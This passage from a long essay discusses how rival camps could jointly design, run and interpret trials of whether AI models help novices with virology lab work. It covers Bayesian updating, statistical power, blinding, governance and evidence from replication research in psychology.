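(0.066 / 0.1485)⁴ × (0.934 / 0.8515)⁷³ ≈ 0.039 × 855 ≈ 33

The odds have fallen a thousandfold, to 33 to 1, although the data are the same. Even this figure is too high, because it depends on 6.6% being exact, and that estimate comes from five people who succeeded. The true rate for novices without AI could easily be 4% or 9%.

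To allow for this, we can give each prediction the control rate that best fits all the results. If AI makes no difference, the best rate for everyone is 9 out of 153, or 5.9%. If AI multiplies success by 2.25, the best fit is about 3.6% without AI and 8.0% with it. We would then expect roughly three successes in the internet group and six in the AI group, but the trial had five and four. The uplift prediction is off by about two people in each group, and the odds against it are only 3.4 to 1.

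| What the camps predicted | Odds against uplift | Someone who starts at 80% ends at | Someone who starts at 20% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with AI | 33,000 to 1 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Ratio, with the control rate fixed at 6.6% | 33 to 1 | 11% | 0.8% |
| Ratio, with the best-fitting control rates | 3.4 to 1 | 54% | 7% |

These percentages hold only if the two predictions are the only possibilities. A modest effect, such as the 1.4-fold gain Hong and colleagues estimated from all tasks combined, would fit the data well and complicate the comparison.

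The calculation with best-fitting rates is the fairest of the three for measuring uplift, because it uses both groups and allows for uncertainty in the baseline. The camps could instead average over a range of control rates they both find plausible, which would give a somewhat different answer. Predicting the success rate itself also has merit, because someone who worries about attacks may care more about how many novices can now do the work than about how much AI adds. 27% was a bad forecast of that rate.

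Whichever method the teams prefer, they have to agree on it before the trial. If they wait until the results are in, a skeptic could sincerely defend the method that gives 33,000 to 1 and a concerned researcher the one that gives 3.4 to 1, and each would suspect the other of choosing a method to get the answer they wanted.

### Why a weak null should move people little

A null result means the researchers found no significant difference. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real.

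Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, and calculated that about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting that difference. On those assumptions, about 14 people would have succeeded without AI and 31 with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had much less power than planned.

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the internet group's actual success rate. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. Odds are successes divided by failures, so an odds ratio of 2 here means an increase from 6.6% to about 12.3%. If AI had nearly doubled novices' success rate, the trial would have missed the effect about two times in three. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

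The organisers chose a test that wrongly finds uplift at most about 5% of the time, so a null result has about a 95% chance if AI makes no difference, compared with 64% if the true odds ratio is 2. A null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely without uplift as with it, and should lower someone's confidence in uplift from 80% to about 73%. If the trial had kept its planned power of 90%, the ratio would have been 9.5 and the same person's confidence should have dropped to about 30%.

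Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. If two more people had succeeded with AI and two fewer without it, the AI group's success rate would have been almost double the other group's.

The trial was much more informative about very large effects. With best-fitting control rates, its results were about 39 times as likely if AI had no effect as if it gave a fivefold uplift. A researcher who was 80% sure that AI multiplied novices' success by five, and otherwise expected no effect, should have dropped to about 9%. Active Site is also somewhat confident that there was no large effect, but calls for a bigger sample to measure a smaller one. An advance statement should name the size of effect that each null result would count against.

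A larger trial would help. The organisers calculated that they needed about 75 people per group, but the same type of calculation gives about 440 for a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 at the observed success rate. The existing trial cost $1.9 million, according to Righetti's essay for METR, and took a team of four more than a year. He says most of the costs are fixed, so six times as many people need not cost six times as much, but finding and housing them would still be hard. Choosing tasks that more novices can complete may be easier.

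The camps should not rely on their own forecasts to decide how many participants they need. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters of social science experiments also tend to overestimate effects. The camps could instead agree in advance to call the result inconclusive if the trial produces fewer than a set number of successes. If a pilot suggests the trial will fall short of that number, they could change the tasks before the main trial begins.

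### Are stated updates cheap talk?

A critic can object that none of this binds anyone. It is easy to write "this result would take me from 80% to 44%", and doing so makes a person look reasonable. When the result arrives, that person can find a flaw in the trial, or report the new number without believing it, and nobody can check what they really think.

Some evidence suggests that people change their minds about as much as they say they will. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021) describes a project in which 1,096 psychologists judged whether published effects were real, then saw the results of large repeat studies. Some participants, chosen at random, also predicted their own reactions. On the whole, psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had predicted, but less than a statistical model implied they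 should if they trusted the new results.

This suggests that most advance statements are honest but too cautious. Participants in an experiment by Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) treated hypothetical evidence as less informative than it was, which may explain the caution. An arbiter could counter this by showing both camps several invented sets of results before the trial, along with the change in belief that each person's own assumptions imply. Anyone who wanted to promise a smaller change would have to explain why.

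The psychologists had less at stake than people whose companies or policies depend on the answer, so the camps may want something firmer than good intentions, such as bets. A concerned researcher who is 80% sure that AI at least doubles success should be willing to risk up to $80 to win $20 on a trial large enough to settle the question. If a first trial really lowers that confidence to 54%, the same person should risk no more than $54 to win $46 on a second. By offering bets before and after the first trial, an arbiter could see whether the bets people would accept had changed along with their stated beliefs.

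But people may decline to bet for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, and the sums are likely to be small compared with what an AI company or a researcher stands to gain or lose from the answer. No one who handles samples or judges success should have money on the outcome. Bets are also much better suited to laboratory results than to outbreaks. If one person puts the annual risk at 0.2% and another at 1%, both expect to wait many decades before an outbreak shows who was closer.

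Public scoring works without money. The Forecasting Research Institute scored its respondents on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards both accuracy and precision. A researcher who gives a wide range to avoid embarrassment loses points, but one who gives a narrow range loses more if it is wrong. Because all 12 questions concerned the same trial, someone who correctly guessed that the tasks would be hard could do well on most of them without knowing much about AI. Scores would be more meaningful over several trials with different tasks and models.

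Scoring also requires names, or at least a record of each person's answers. In an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate would rise to 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By early 2025, as METR notes, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions of this kind. Yet the median estimate in the later survey was again 0.3%.

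The medians can't show whether people failed to revise their estimates as they had said they would, even if it may look that way. The two surveys asked different groups of people, the later one also counted outbreaks that caused great economic damage, and beating most individual experts is not the same as matching a top team. If each person had a lasting record, an arbiter could ask those whose condition had come true why their estimate had or had not changed.

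The objection is therefore much stronger for beliefs about catastrophe than for predictions about a trial, which the trial will soon check. For the larger question, the camps could make promises about actions as well as beliefs. Righetti urges AI companies to think in advance about which trial results would require safeguards. A company could promise to tighten its biology safeguards if uplift was clearly above the agreed threshold and to loosen some of them if it was clearly below, and outsiders could check whether it kept that promise. Skeptics and concerned researchers who advise governments could likewise name the rules they would support after each result.

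## Running the trial and judging the result

Even a detailed agreement leaves many decisions to the people who run the trial, such as what to do about a spoiled sample, a participant who misses a week, or a target that proves unreachable. Either camp may suspect that a decision helped the other, so the camps need to agree beforehand on who makes each decision and who else must approve it.

### Who does what

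The table compares how work was divided in Active Site's novice trial, as Hong and colleagues describe it, with how it could be divided in a joint trial.

| Job | Novice trial | Joint trial |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Active Site, through universities, social media and community events | Both camps approve the entry rules and see a summary of who enrolled |
| Training people to use AI | One course for everyone, before random assignment | Both camps review the course and may sit in |
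| Assigning people to groups | An independent statistician | The same |
| Scoring | Staff who did not know who had AI, mostly using instruments and fixed cut-offs | The same, with each camp rechecking some samples |
| Ruling on attendance | Three outside experts who did not know who had AI | One expert chosen by each camp, and a third by both |
| Holding the data | Active Site | The arbiter |
| Approving changes | Active Site, with an ethics board | Both camps and the ethics board, with the arbiter breaking ties |

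Some of these arrangements would already satisfy a suspicious opponent. The statistician assigned participants to groups using random numbers that a US government service publishes at regular intervals, and the organisers had registered in advance which publication times they would use. An auditor can therefore rerun the assignment and confirm that nobody steered able people into one group.

An opponent would probably have asked more about other parts of the trial. Two of the three experts who ruled on attendance had published work showing how well AI does on biology benchmarks. They had little chance to influence the result, because they judged only attendance and completion records, but a skeptic would still want to choose one of the three.

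The two groups also worked in separate areas, and safety officers supervised everyone. Hong and colleagues report that only two coordinators knew which participants had AI. A member of the opposing team who was on site could have checked whether anyone else found out, since anyone supervising a room may notice whether the people in it are using a chatbot.

### Where to run the trial

The simplest arrangement is for a neutral laboratory to run the whole trial, much as a neutral consortium ran the study of consciousness. Staff with no stake in the result have less reason to encourage one group more than the other. But such a laboratory may be hard to find. In his essay for METR, Righetti writes that trials are limited more by a shortage of talented people, especially those who can organise a trial well, than by a lack of money. He suggests that government AI safety institutes could run trials.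 But a skeptic may doubt that an institute set up to study AI's dangers is neutral, and a concerned researcher may distrust a laboratory that takes money from AI companies.

Alternatively, each camp could run its own site under one protocol. If both sites got the same result, neither camp could blame the other's staff. But dividing the novice trial's 153 participants between two sites would leave about 38 people in each group at each site, of whom only about two would complete the core tasks. Even if AI made no difference, the AI group would do better at one site and worse at the other about one time in three. Each camp could then cite the result it preferred, so the camps would have to agree to judge only the combined result.

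If the sites differed greatly, the camps could exchange staff. A participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues described sending a junior researcher to the opponent's laboratory to work with a junior researcher there on finding out why the two teams kept getting different results.

The cheapest arrangement is for one camp to run the trial and the other to audit it. The auditor would visit without notice, see the raw records and hear about every proposed change before it took effect. However, the auditor depends on the records the other team keeps and may know the laboratory less well. An auditor who joins after the design is final can find only mistakes in how it is carried out.

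A mixture of these arrangements is probably best for a first joint trial. An experienced team would run one site, with an auditor from each camp present and an independent statistician. This would make good use of the few people who know how to do the work. Active Site plans to repeat its study and has invited funders, research institutions and policymakers to collaborate.

### Changing the rules after the start

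The organisers of the novice trial changed several rules after it had begun. On the second day, they found that few participants were passing the opening test of measuring liquids, which was required before any other task. They began accepting less exact results, and after ten days they let everyone move on. These changes applied to both groups and did not alter what counted as success. Waiting a week for an opponent's approval would have done more harm than the changes themselves, because participants had only 39 sessions.

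The organisers also reduced the amount of DNA required in each sample before anyone had submitted one, because the kits they supplied could not hold the original amount.

Cutting the virus target to a fifth was more serious, because it affected the primary endpoint and came after the last session. The organisers based the new target on what their own staff could achieve, and they still did not know who had used AI when they set it.

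Even when group assignments are hidden, someone who can see the combined results could make the groups look alike by setting a target so high that almost nobody passes or so low that almost everybody does. Nothing suggests that Active Site did this. Its change made the target easier in a trial with very few successes, which improved the chance of seeing a difference.

An opponent with a veto could have insisted on publishing the results under both targets. A concerned researcher would also have had good reason to ask staff to attempt the task before the trial with the same supplies as participants, because if the target is unreachable, neither group succeeds, and a skeptic could present that as evidence that AI does not help.

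The same example shows the danger of a veto, because a skeptic who was happy with no successes could have refused to lower the target. The camps should therefore agree on a deadline of a few days, after which the arbiter decides and the paper reports both versions.

An opponent could also have influenced the choice of statistical test. The organisers registered the primary endpoint and a test for it before the trial. After the trial started, but before they learned who had used AI, they registered a full analysis plan that switched to a test for small numbers of successes. The result for the primary endpoint was far from significant on either test.

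For the task of growing cells, however, it mattered. As 95 of the 153 participants succeeded, the reason for the switch did not apply. Calculated from the published counts, the original test in its usual form says that chance would produce so large a gap in AI's favour about 4% of the time, which is below the trial's 5% limit for significance. The new test gives 6%. (A common correction to the original test also brings it to about 6%.)

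The organisers made this change in good faith, without knowing whom it would help, but it may have eliminated the only statistically significant difference in success rates favouring AI in the full sample. A risk-concerned team could have asked to keep the original test wherever successes were plentiful. A p-value of 4% is almost the same evidence as one of 6%, so the two teams would do better not to base their conclusion on which side of 5% a result falls.

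Registering the trial before it started prevented the organisers from making a more important change, which would have been to choose growing cells as the main result after seeing that it was the core task with the strongest evidence that AI had helped. An ethics board also approved every amendment to the protocol, but such boards mainly protect participants and have no particular reason to ask whether a change favours one camp.

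### The advisory board and the funders

The trial had an advisory board of ten experts in fields such as biosecurity, virology and national security. The board advised on the design, considered whether publishing could help an attacker, and authorised publication. Two members represented funders. One came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, and the other from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing biological catastrophes.

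Hong and colleagues write that their funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. They also thank staff at six AI companies, including the three whose models participants used, for help with the design and operations.

This involvement had practical benefits, because a developer has to cooperate before anyone can test its models without their usual safety filters, and people outside the research team should consider whether a paper contains dangerous details. But a reader who distrusts AI companies will notice that an industry representative sat on the board that authorised publication, and a reader who thinks biosecurity groups exaggerate the danger could say the same about the other funder. There is no evidence that either funder tried to influence the result, but neither reader can see what the board discussed.

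A joint trial could avoid most of this suspicion by separating decisions about safety from decisions about publication. A small panel, with a member chosen by each camp, could remove dangerous details but would not be allowed to withhold the number of people who succeeded in each trial group. Funders could comment on the design in writing, and the camps could publish those comments, but funders would have no vote on whether the paper was published. The camps should also promise at the start to publish whatever the result, as the members of one project in the survey by Isch and colleagues did.

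### Judging the result

After the last session, the arbiter would lock the data so that nobody could alter them. Both camps would then analyse a blinded copy, which hides which participants had access to AI.

One way to blind the data is to call the groups A and B, but this can still reveal the result. Anyone who saw four successes in one group and five in the other would know that the trial had found no clear difference, whichever group had AI. A disappointed side could then argue for another analysis.

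It would be safer to shuffle the group labels among the participants first. The camps could then check that their programs worked and gave matching answers without learning anything about uplift. Once both had approved the analysis, the arbiter would release the real labels.

Having more than one team analyse the data is worthwhile. A participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues discovered that their team's findings had contradicted an existing model partly because of an analytical decision the team had made. In another project, the adversaries left the analysis to a neutral co-author and reported hardly any conflict. A joint trial could use both methods, with a neutral analyst producing the main result and each camp checking it.

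The arbiter would then apply the interpretation the camps had agreed on. If they had set the threshold at doubling, for example, they would have to call the novice trial inconclusive in their joint paper. Neither camp could write in the summary that AI does not help novices, or that it probably does.

Each camp would also publish a short comment, which the other could correct on facts but not on opinions. In the comment, the camp should give each person's new estimates next to the changes they had promised and explain any gap. It should also separate the objections it raised before the trial from those it raised only after the result.

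### How a side can still escape

A side can follow this whole procedure and still deny that the result matters. The forum essay *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* calls the novice trial a landmark but argues that it probably measured the wrong thing. It questions the participants' experience, motivation and skill with AI. It also points out that an attacker may prefer a model that anyone can download and retrain for biology, though it concedes that such models usually lag only slightly behind the best ones.

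Several of these objections are reasonable, but most concern features that the organisers had fixed before the first session. In an adversarial collaboration, each side would have to raise them before it knew which side they would help. The two sides could agree that neither may object to the design once both have signed it. They could still object to events during the trial, such as a broken freezer or people in the control arm secretly using AI.

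Researchers can check other excuses if the organisers collect the right information. The participants scored about 115 on a test of nonverbal reasoning, where the average is 100, and attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions. These figures would count against a concerned researcher's claim that AI did not help because the participants were unusually weak. If AI had helped greatly, a skeptic could have cited the same scores to argue that the participants were unusually able.

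The organisers gave this test at the end, and only 127 people took it, so it provides little information about those who left. The teams in a joint trial should give it at the start and agree on what range of scores would make the group acceptable.

The claim that participants used AI badly is harder to settle. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A skeptic may conclude that people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading about it. The essay's suggested explanation is that people did not know what the models could do. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped. Either camp can explain this shift, which strengthens the case for adding a coached group.

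The most durable excuse for rejecting a result is that newer models would do better. The review by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that this is often a fair point, but developers release models so often that the disappointed side will nearly always have a newer one to cite.

The camps could limit this excuse by agreeing beforehand when a negative result expires. They could save the questions that participants asked during the trial and put them to each new model. If the share of correct answers rose by more than an agreed amount, both camps would treat the old result as expired and run another trial. Otherwise the result would stand, even if the new model was much better at other things.

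Skeptics could also explain away a trial that found large uplift. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. A skeptic could accept that AI helped novices with the trial's tasks but argue that this is weak evidence that it would help them unleash a real pathogen.

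The camps can check for this disagreement before the trial. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, most respondents thought success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza virus. Someone who had put that in writing would find it hard to call the tasks irrelevant later.

Some apparent excuses for a negative result are legitimate. The essay is right that little uplift for novices does not mean little risk, since the danger may come from trained people. A concerned researcher who said so before the trial can fully accept a negative result and hardly change their estimate of the risk, but should expect readers to be suspicious if they raise the point only afterwards.

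None of this binds people outside the project, as the consciousness study showed. Publishing the design for comment before the trial would at least let them object while the camps could still change it.

### Access and secrecy

Both teams need access to models without the usual safety filters and to transcripts in which those models may give dangerous advice. Developers decide who gets this access and have good reasons to limit it, as Anthropic does with Mythos 5.

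This could leave few skeptics to choose from. Someone who thinks AI adds little danger may never have applied for access, and a biologist who has publicly criticised a company may doubt that the company would grant it. People who have access may need it for their work and so be reluctant to upset the developer. Before the trial, each developer should promise in writing to give both teams the same access and not to withdraw it because of what either team finds or says.

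Researchers can study transcripts without publishing them. SecureBio and RAND, which had both helped with the novice trial, reviewed its transcripts and reported general conclusions with selected examples. A skeptical team might classify some of the models' mistakes differently, or blame the participants for more of them, so a joint trial should give both camps the complete record.

Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to check that the camps agreed. A statement that both sides approved the design could omit that a skeptic gave in on an important point, or that an auditor never saw the transcripts. Each member of both teams should therefore sign a public statement of what they had access to, what they approved and any objections they still had. The safety group could remove dangerous details from these statements, but not criticism.

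The camps could also publish a digital fingerprint of the confidential agreement before the trial. This is a short code calculated from the document, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. Anyone allowed to read the agreement could later confirm that nobody had changed it after the results came in.

This would not show that the agreement was fair. To show that, each camp could name a trusted person outside the project to read the confidential material and report publicly whether the summary was accurate. Readers would still have to trust one of these people, but they could choose the one who shared their doubts.

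### Cost and delay

Righetti compares the novice trial's cost of $1.9 million with an estimated $400,000 for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, LAB-Bench. A trial costs about as much as a benchmark but takes much longer. Four frontier models came out while the participants were working, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session.

If two people from each camp and an arbiter each spent half their time negotiating for six months, they would add 1.25 person-years of work to the four or more that the novice trial's team put in, an increase of up to about 30%. The financial cost seems acceptable, but AI can change a lot in six months. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, most participants found their adversarial collaborations harder than ordinary projects, and one said that agreeing on methods was very complex.

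Trials already take too long to inform most release decisions, even without time spent on negotiation. Righetti writes that companies typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to release. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that companies use for each release can be trusted. If companies ever need constant evidence, he suggests, researchers could keep recruiting participants as new models appear.

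Either plan would suit an adversarial collaboration, because the camps would negotiate the full design once and then discuss only the changes. They could negotiate the first design while the organisers sought ethical approval and tested the tasks. They could also limit the talks to three months, after which the arbiter would choose between their final proposals on anything still in dispute.

Some of the time might be recovered later, since Isch and colleagues think that effort at the start can reduce conflict afterwards. The novice trial shows how long such conflict can last. SecureBio and RAND published their explanation of why AI had not helped more in November 2026, over eight months after the trial's paper and more than fourteen months after its last session. If opponents had been required to agree beforehand on what would count as bad advice, they might have had an answer ready with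 the results.

The delay matters most when a company can't reverse its decision. If a trial finds large uplift from a model that people use through a company's own service, the company can tighten the safeguards. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in such cases if misuse is unlikely. Once people have downloaded a model, the company can't take the copies back, so results that arrive a year later can influence only the next release.

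## Whether it catches more error than friendly replication

Nobody appears to have directly compared adversarial collaboration with friendly replication. Searches up to December 2026 found no project that gave some studies to rivals and others to sympathetic teams, then counted the errors each exposed. The indirect evidence comes mostly from psychology and suggests that the methods catch different errors. A friendly replication is better at showing that a result was luck or that someone made a mistake in the laboratory. A rival who helps design the study is more likely to notice that it measures the wrong thing, or to stop the authors from claiming too much.

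### Four kinds of error

The table sorts the ways a trial can mislead by what each method can do about them.

| Error | Example from an uplift trial | Friendly replication | Rival at the design stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | The few people able to finish happen to be in one group | Can expose it if the repeat is large enough | Can only ask for more participants |
| Faulty execution | Supplies spoil, or the control arm secretly uses AI | Often exposes it, especially at a new site | Exposes little unless the rival also audits the trial |
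| An assumption built into the design | Four hours of training is enough to get good help from a chatbot | Usually repeats it | Has a motive to challenge it |
| Over-reading the result | "AI adds no danger", concluded from a null result among novices | Usually accepts it | Can refuse to sign it |

Friendly replications expose false alarms caused by chance much more reliably than effects missed by chance. If a first trial reports uplift only by chance, an identical second trial probably won't. But a trial the size of Active Site's would probably miss even a doubling of the odds of success, and so would a repeat. Combining the data from both trials would raise the chance of detecting an effect that size from 36% to a little over half.

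Staff who repeat their own trial may also repeat a mistake they never noticed, so a different site is a better check on execution.

Adversarial collaboration can also catch errors earlier than friendly replication. A rival can object to a weak control arm before anyone has recruited a participant, when the flaw is far cheaper to fix. A friendly team has to run a second trial before it can learn anything.

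Friendly replicators find it hard to notice when a study reads too much into its results, because they tend to agree with the conclusion. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (Blohm, Isik and colleagues, 2024) describes how a neuroscience conference brought together 15 teams of researchers who disagreed. Many teams found that the same result could support opposite theories, depending on the reader's assumptions. Working with an opponent made each side state those assumptions and say what its theory was meant to explain.

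Some participants in the survey by Isch and colleagues came away with less trust in their own field. One had become more convinced that researchers often design experiments in ways that help them support an argument.

### A simple model of detection

Suppose a checker can find a design error only if they do not share the assumption behind it. If *s* is the chance that they share the assumption and *d* is the chance that they notice the error when they don't, then:

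chance of finding the error = (1 − *s*) × *d*

Nobody has measured these quantities for uplift trials, so the numbers here are illustrative. Let *d* be 50% for everyone. A sympathetic checker who shares the assumption 80% of the time has a 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, chance of finding the error. A rival who shares it 30% of the time has a 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, chance.

Adding more sympathetic checkers may not help much. If members of a camp either all share an assumption or all reject it, even a large number of sympathetic checkers could find at most 20% of the design errors, while rivals could find up to 70%.

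A rival may find fewer errors than a sympathetic checker if, for example, it understands the work less well or sees only a summary of it. The rival would fall behind if its chance of noticing an unshared error dropped below about 14%. This could happen in an uplift trial if a developer gave one team full transcripts and the other only selected extracts.

Rivals may also share more assumptions than expected. If a project recruited two moderates who had trained in similar laboratories, they could share as many as friendly replicators do.

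Negotiation can also create errors. In the example, the rival finds 25 more flaws than the friend in 100 flawed designs, but that advantage disappears if compromises between the two sides introduce flaws into 25 designs that would otherwise have had none.

The balance also depends on which errors are common. Suppose a friendly replication finds 60% of the errors caused by chance or execution, while a rival finds 20% of them by asking for a larger sample or visiting the laboratory.

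| Share of errors that lie in the design | Found by friendly replication | Found by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 23% |
| 50% | 35% | 28% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% |

On these numbers, the rival finds more errors than a friendly replicator only if more than about 62% of all errors are in the design. Treating exaggerated conclusions as errors would favor the rival, but penalizing false alarms, which are objections that sound serious and turn out not to matter, would count against both methods.

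### How often authors confirm their own results

If friendly replicators tend to overlook errors, researchers should confirm their own findings more often than outsiders do. In *Replications in Psychology Research*, Makel, Plucker and Hegarty (2012) searched the full publication history of 100 psychology journals and examined 500 articles that used the term "replication". Most of the actual replications succeeded, but success was significantly less likely when the replication and the original study had no author in common.

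Makel and Plucker then did the same for 100 education journals. The American Educational Research Association's *Study Details Shortage of Replication in Education Research* (2014) gives these success rates:

| Who repeated the study | Succeeded |
|---|---|
| The original authors, in the same paper | 88.7% |
| A team with at least one original author, in a new paper | 70.6% |
| A completely new team | 54% |

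The gap between the top and bottom rows is about 35 points. About half of it lies between the first two rows, both of which involve original authors, so authors' bias towards their own work is unlikely to explain all of it. Selection is a likely reason for the rest. Authors who fail to repeat a result may never publish it, or may publish it without mentioning the failed attempt. Strangers may also choose to repeat findings they already doubt, which would lower their success rate even if everybody ran equally careful studies.

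The counts have other limits. They compare the original authors with new teams, which are not necessarily rivals. They also treat agreement with the original as success, although a failed replication can be wrong. *Estimating the Prevalence of Replication Research Is Challenging*, a later re-examination of the psychology study, found that database searches of this kind miss more than 80% of the articles whose authors say they replicated something, so the sample may be unusual.

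The survey *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* shows how much selection might matter. Of the 874 respondents who said they had tried to repeat their own published work, 373 (43%) had failed at least once. So researchers do catch their own errors, or at least get results that should make them look for errors. But only 36% of the 874 had published their most recent attempt. Among those who had tried to repeat other people's work, 82% reported at least one failure. The two failure rates are not directly comparable, because someone who tries to repeat many studies has more chances to fail.

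Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, used a project in which outside teams had repeated 100 psychology studies. Findings that the original authors had shown more than once in the same paper were no more likely to hold up than those shown only once. This casts doubt on friendly replication even as a way to catch chance results. A repeat can expose a chance result only if researchers report it when it fails, so the organisers of an uplift trial would have to register any repeat beforehand and promise to publish it.

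The psychologist Daryl Bem's work on precognition is an extreme case. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (Laws, 2016) describes his nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, in which people seemed to respond to events that had not happened yet. In one, they remembered words better if they practised them after the test. Few psychologists believed the results. If loose methods produced the first result, eight more experiments by the same author with the same methods could easily produce it again.

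Friendly replication is also less common than it was in Makel and Plucker's sample, where the original team carried out about half of the repeats. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* looked at 177 replication studies from 2018 and 2019, about half of them in psychology. Only 9% shared an author with the original, and 66% had neither a shared author nor any reported contact with the original team. But few outside teams have the laboratory, the money and the access to unrestricted models that a biological uplift trial requires, so a repeat of one is more likely to come from the original team or its allies.

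### Allegiance and the experimenter

Psychotherapy trials offer a closer parallel to uplift trials, because they often compare two treatments and the researchers often prefer one of them. In 1999, Luborsky and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between researchers' allegiance and the results of such comparisons. In 2013, Munder and colleagues combined 30 meta-analyses and put the correlation at about 0.26, which is much weaker but still suggests that the favoured therapy tends to come out ahead.

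Allegiance may influence the result through the design. A researcher who believes in one therapy may train its therapists well and offer a stripped-down version of the other. Similarly, a team running an uplift trial could give the AI group expert coaching and the control group a poor search tool, or train the AI group so little that it hardly benefits. But the correlation between allegiance and results does not prove bias, since researchers may prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it worked.

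Richard Wiseman, who is skeptical of psychic abilities, and Marilyn Schlitz, who is not, ran a more direct test of whether the experimenter affects the result. In the 1990s they each ran the same experiment in the same laboratory with the same equipment. The participant sat in one room while the experimenter sat in another, sometimes watching them on a television screen and sometimes looking away. Sensors recorded whether the participant's skin reacted to being stared at. Schlitz's participants seemed to react, and Wiseman's did not. They got the same pattern in a second study.

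The two experimenters had agreed on the procedure, so a difference in the written design could not explain the results. A skeptic might suspect chance or some small difference in how Schlitz treated people, while a believer might say that only she could produce the effect. Their third study, which Isch and colleagues include in their list of adversarial collaborations, tried to separate the effect of greeting participants from the effect of staring at them. It found no significant effect for either experimenter, so there was no effect to attribute to greeting or staring.

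Wiseman and Schlitz designed their experiments jointly, but they still needed to repeat them to find that an apparent pattern did not hold up. Their experience also supports keeping the people who handle participants and samples unaware of who has AI, even when both camps have approved the protocol.

Wiseman and two other skeptics later repeated one of Bem's precognition experiments and found no effect. They explained in The Psychologist that they had used Bem's own instructions and the same number of participants because believers could have blamed any change for a failed replication. An outside critic must therefore either copy a design they may distrust or improve it and risk giving its defenders an excuse. In an adversarial collaboration, the defender approves the improvements before the study begins.

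Critics have biases of their own. Laws quotes the psychologist David Bakan, who warned in the 1960s that people who replicate a study should watch for their own wish to prove the original researcher wrong.

### Whether skill explains the difference

Original authors might confirm their own results more often because they know how to run the experiment properly. If so, a friendly team would be the better choice for a replication, and we would learn little from outsiders' failures to replicate the result.

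Many psychologists made this argument after the project that Kunert used. In that project, 97 of the 100 original findings had been significant, but only about 36% of the repeats were. For 11 of the repeats, the original authors had raised concerns about the new design beforehand, and the team had not fully dealt with them. Only one of those 11 succeeded.

Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) retested ten of these cases in *Many Labs 5*. They revised each design and sent it to expert reviewers before collecting any data. Several laboratories then ran both the old and revised versions, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding. If the experts had found the real reason for the failures, the revised versions should have produced larger effects.

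The revised designs produced barely larger effects than the old ones. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 the largest possible, the median effect was 0.04 with the old designs and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. The Center for Open Science's *Replications of replications suggest that prior failures to replicate were not due to failure to replicate well* reports that, with all the evidence combined, only four of the ten effects were statistically significant, three of them weakly.

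Other evidence also counts against replicators' skill as an explanation for whether a replication succeeds. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* (Protzko and Schooler, 2020) examined 100 attempts to replicate five well-known findings and found that researchers with stronger publication records were no more likely to succeed. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration) found that, across its own 100 replications, the strength of the original evidence predicted success better than the characteristics of either team.

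This evidence applies only partly to laboratory biology. Many of the psychology studies used questionnaires or simple computer tasks that any competent team could run. An uplift trial needs people who can keep cells alive, move samples without mixing them up and supervise dozens of beginners for weeks. A friendly team with that experience may well make fewer mistakes than a rival without it.

In *Many Labs 5*, the original authors had a strong motive to find faults in replication designs that might embarrass them, but the faults they found made almost no difference to the results. An opponent in an uplift trial may likewise spend months fighting over details that don't affect the result. However, most of the effects studied seem to have been tiny or absent, so the project could not show how much expert advice helps when the effect is real.

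The same problem undermined *Many Labs 4*, which tried to compare replications done with and without the original authors' help. The replications tested the claim that people defend their cultural values more strongly after thinking about their own death. According to Lakens (2022), in *Collaborative Author Involved Replication Studies*, 17 laboratories collected data from 1,550 people and found a difference of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). The original finding did not appear with or without the authors' help. The researchers call the results "non-diagnostic" on whether involving the original authors makes a difference, in a passage quoted by FORRT's *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*.

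So the project that came closest to a fair comparison could not make one. It also shows that a future comparison would need both effects that researchers already know to be real and effects they know to be false.

### A flaw that repetition would have missed

A dispute over money and happiness shows most clearly what a rival can find. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton concluded from more than 450,000 responses to an American survey that people's day-to-day happiness rises with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth later used phones to ask 33,391 employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and collected over 1.7 million answers. In his data, average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000.

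The samples were too large for chance to plausibly explain the conflicting results. If each side had kept repeating its own survey, Kahneman and Deaton would probably have kept finding a plateau, and Killingsworth a steady rise.

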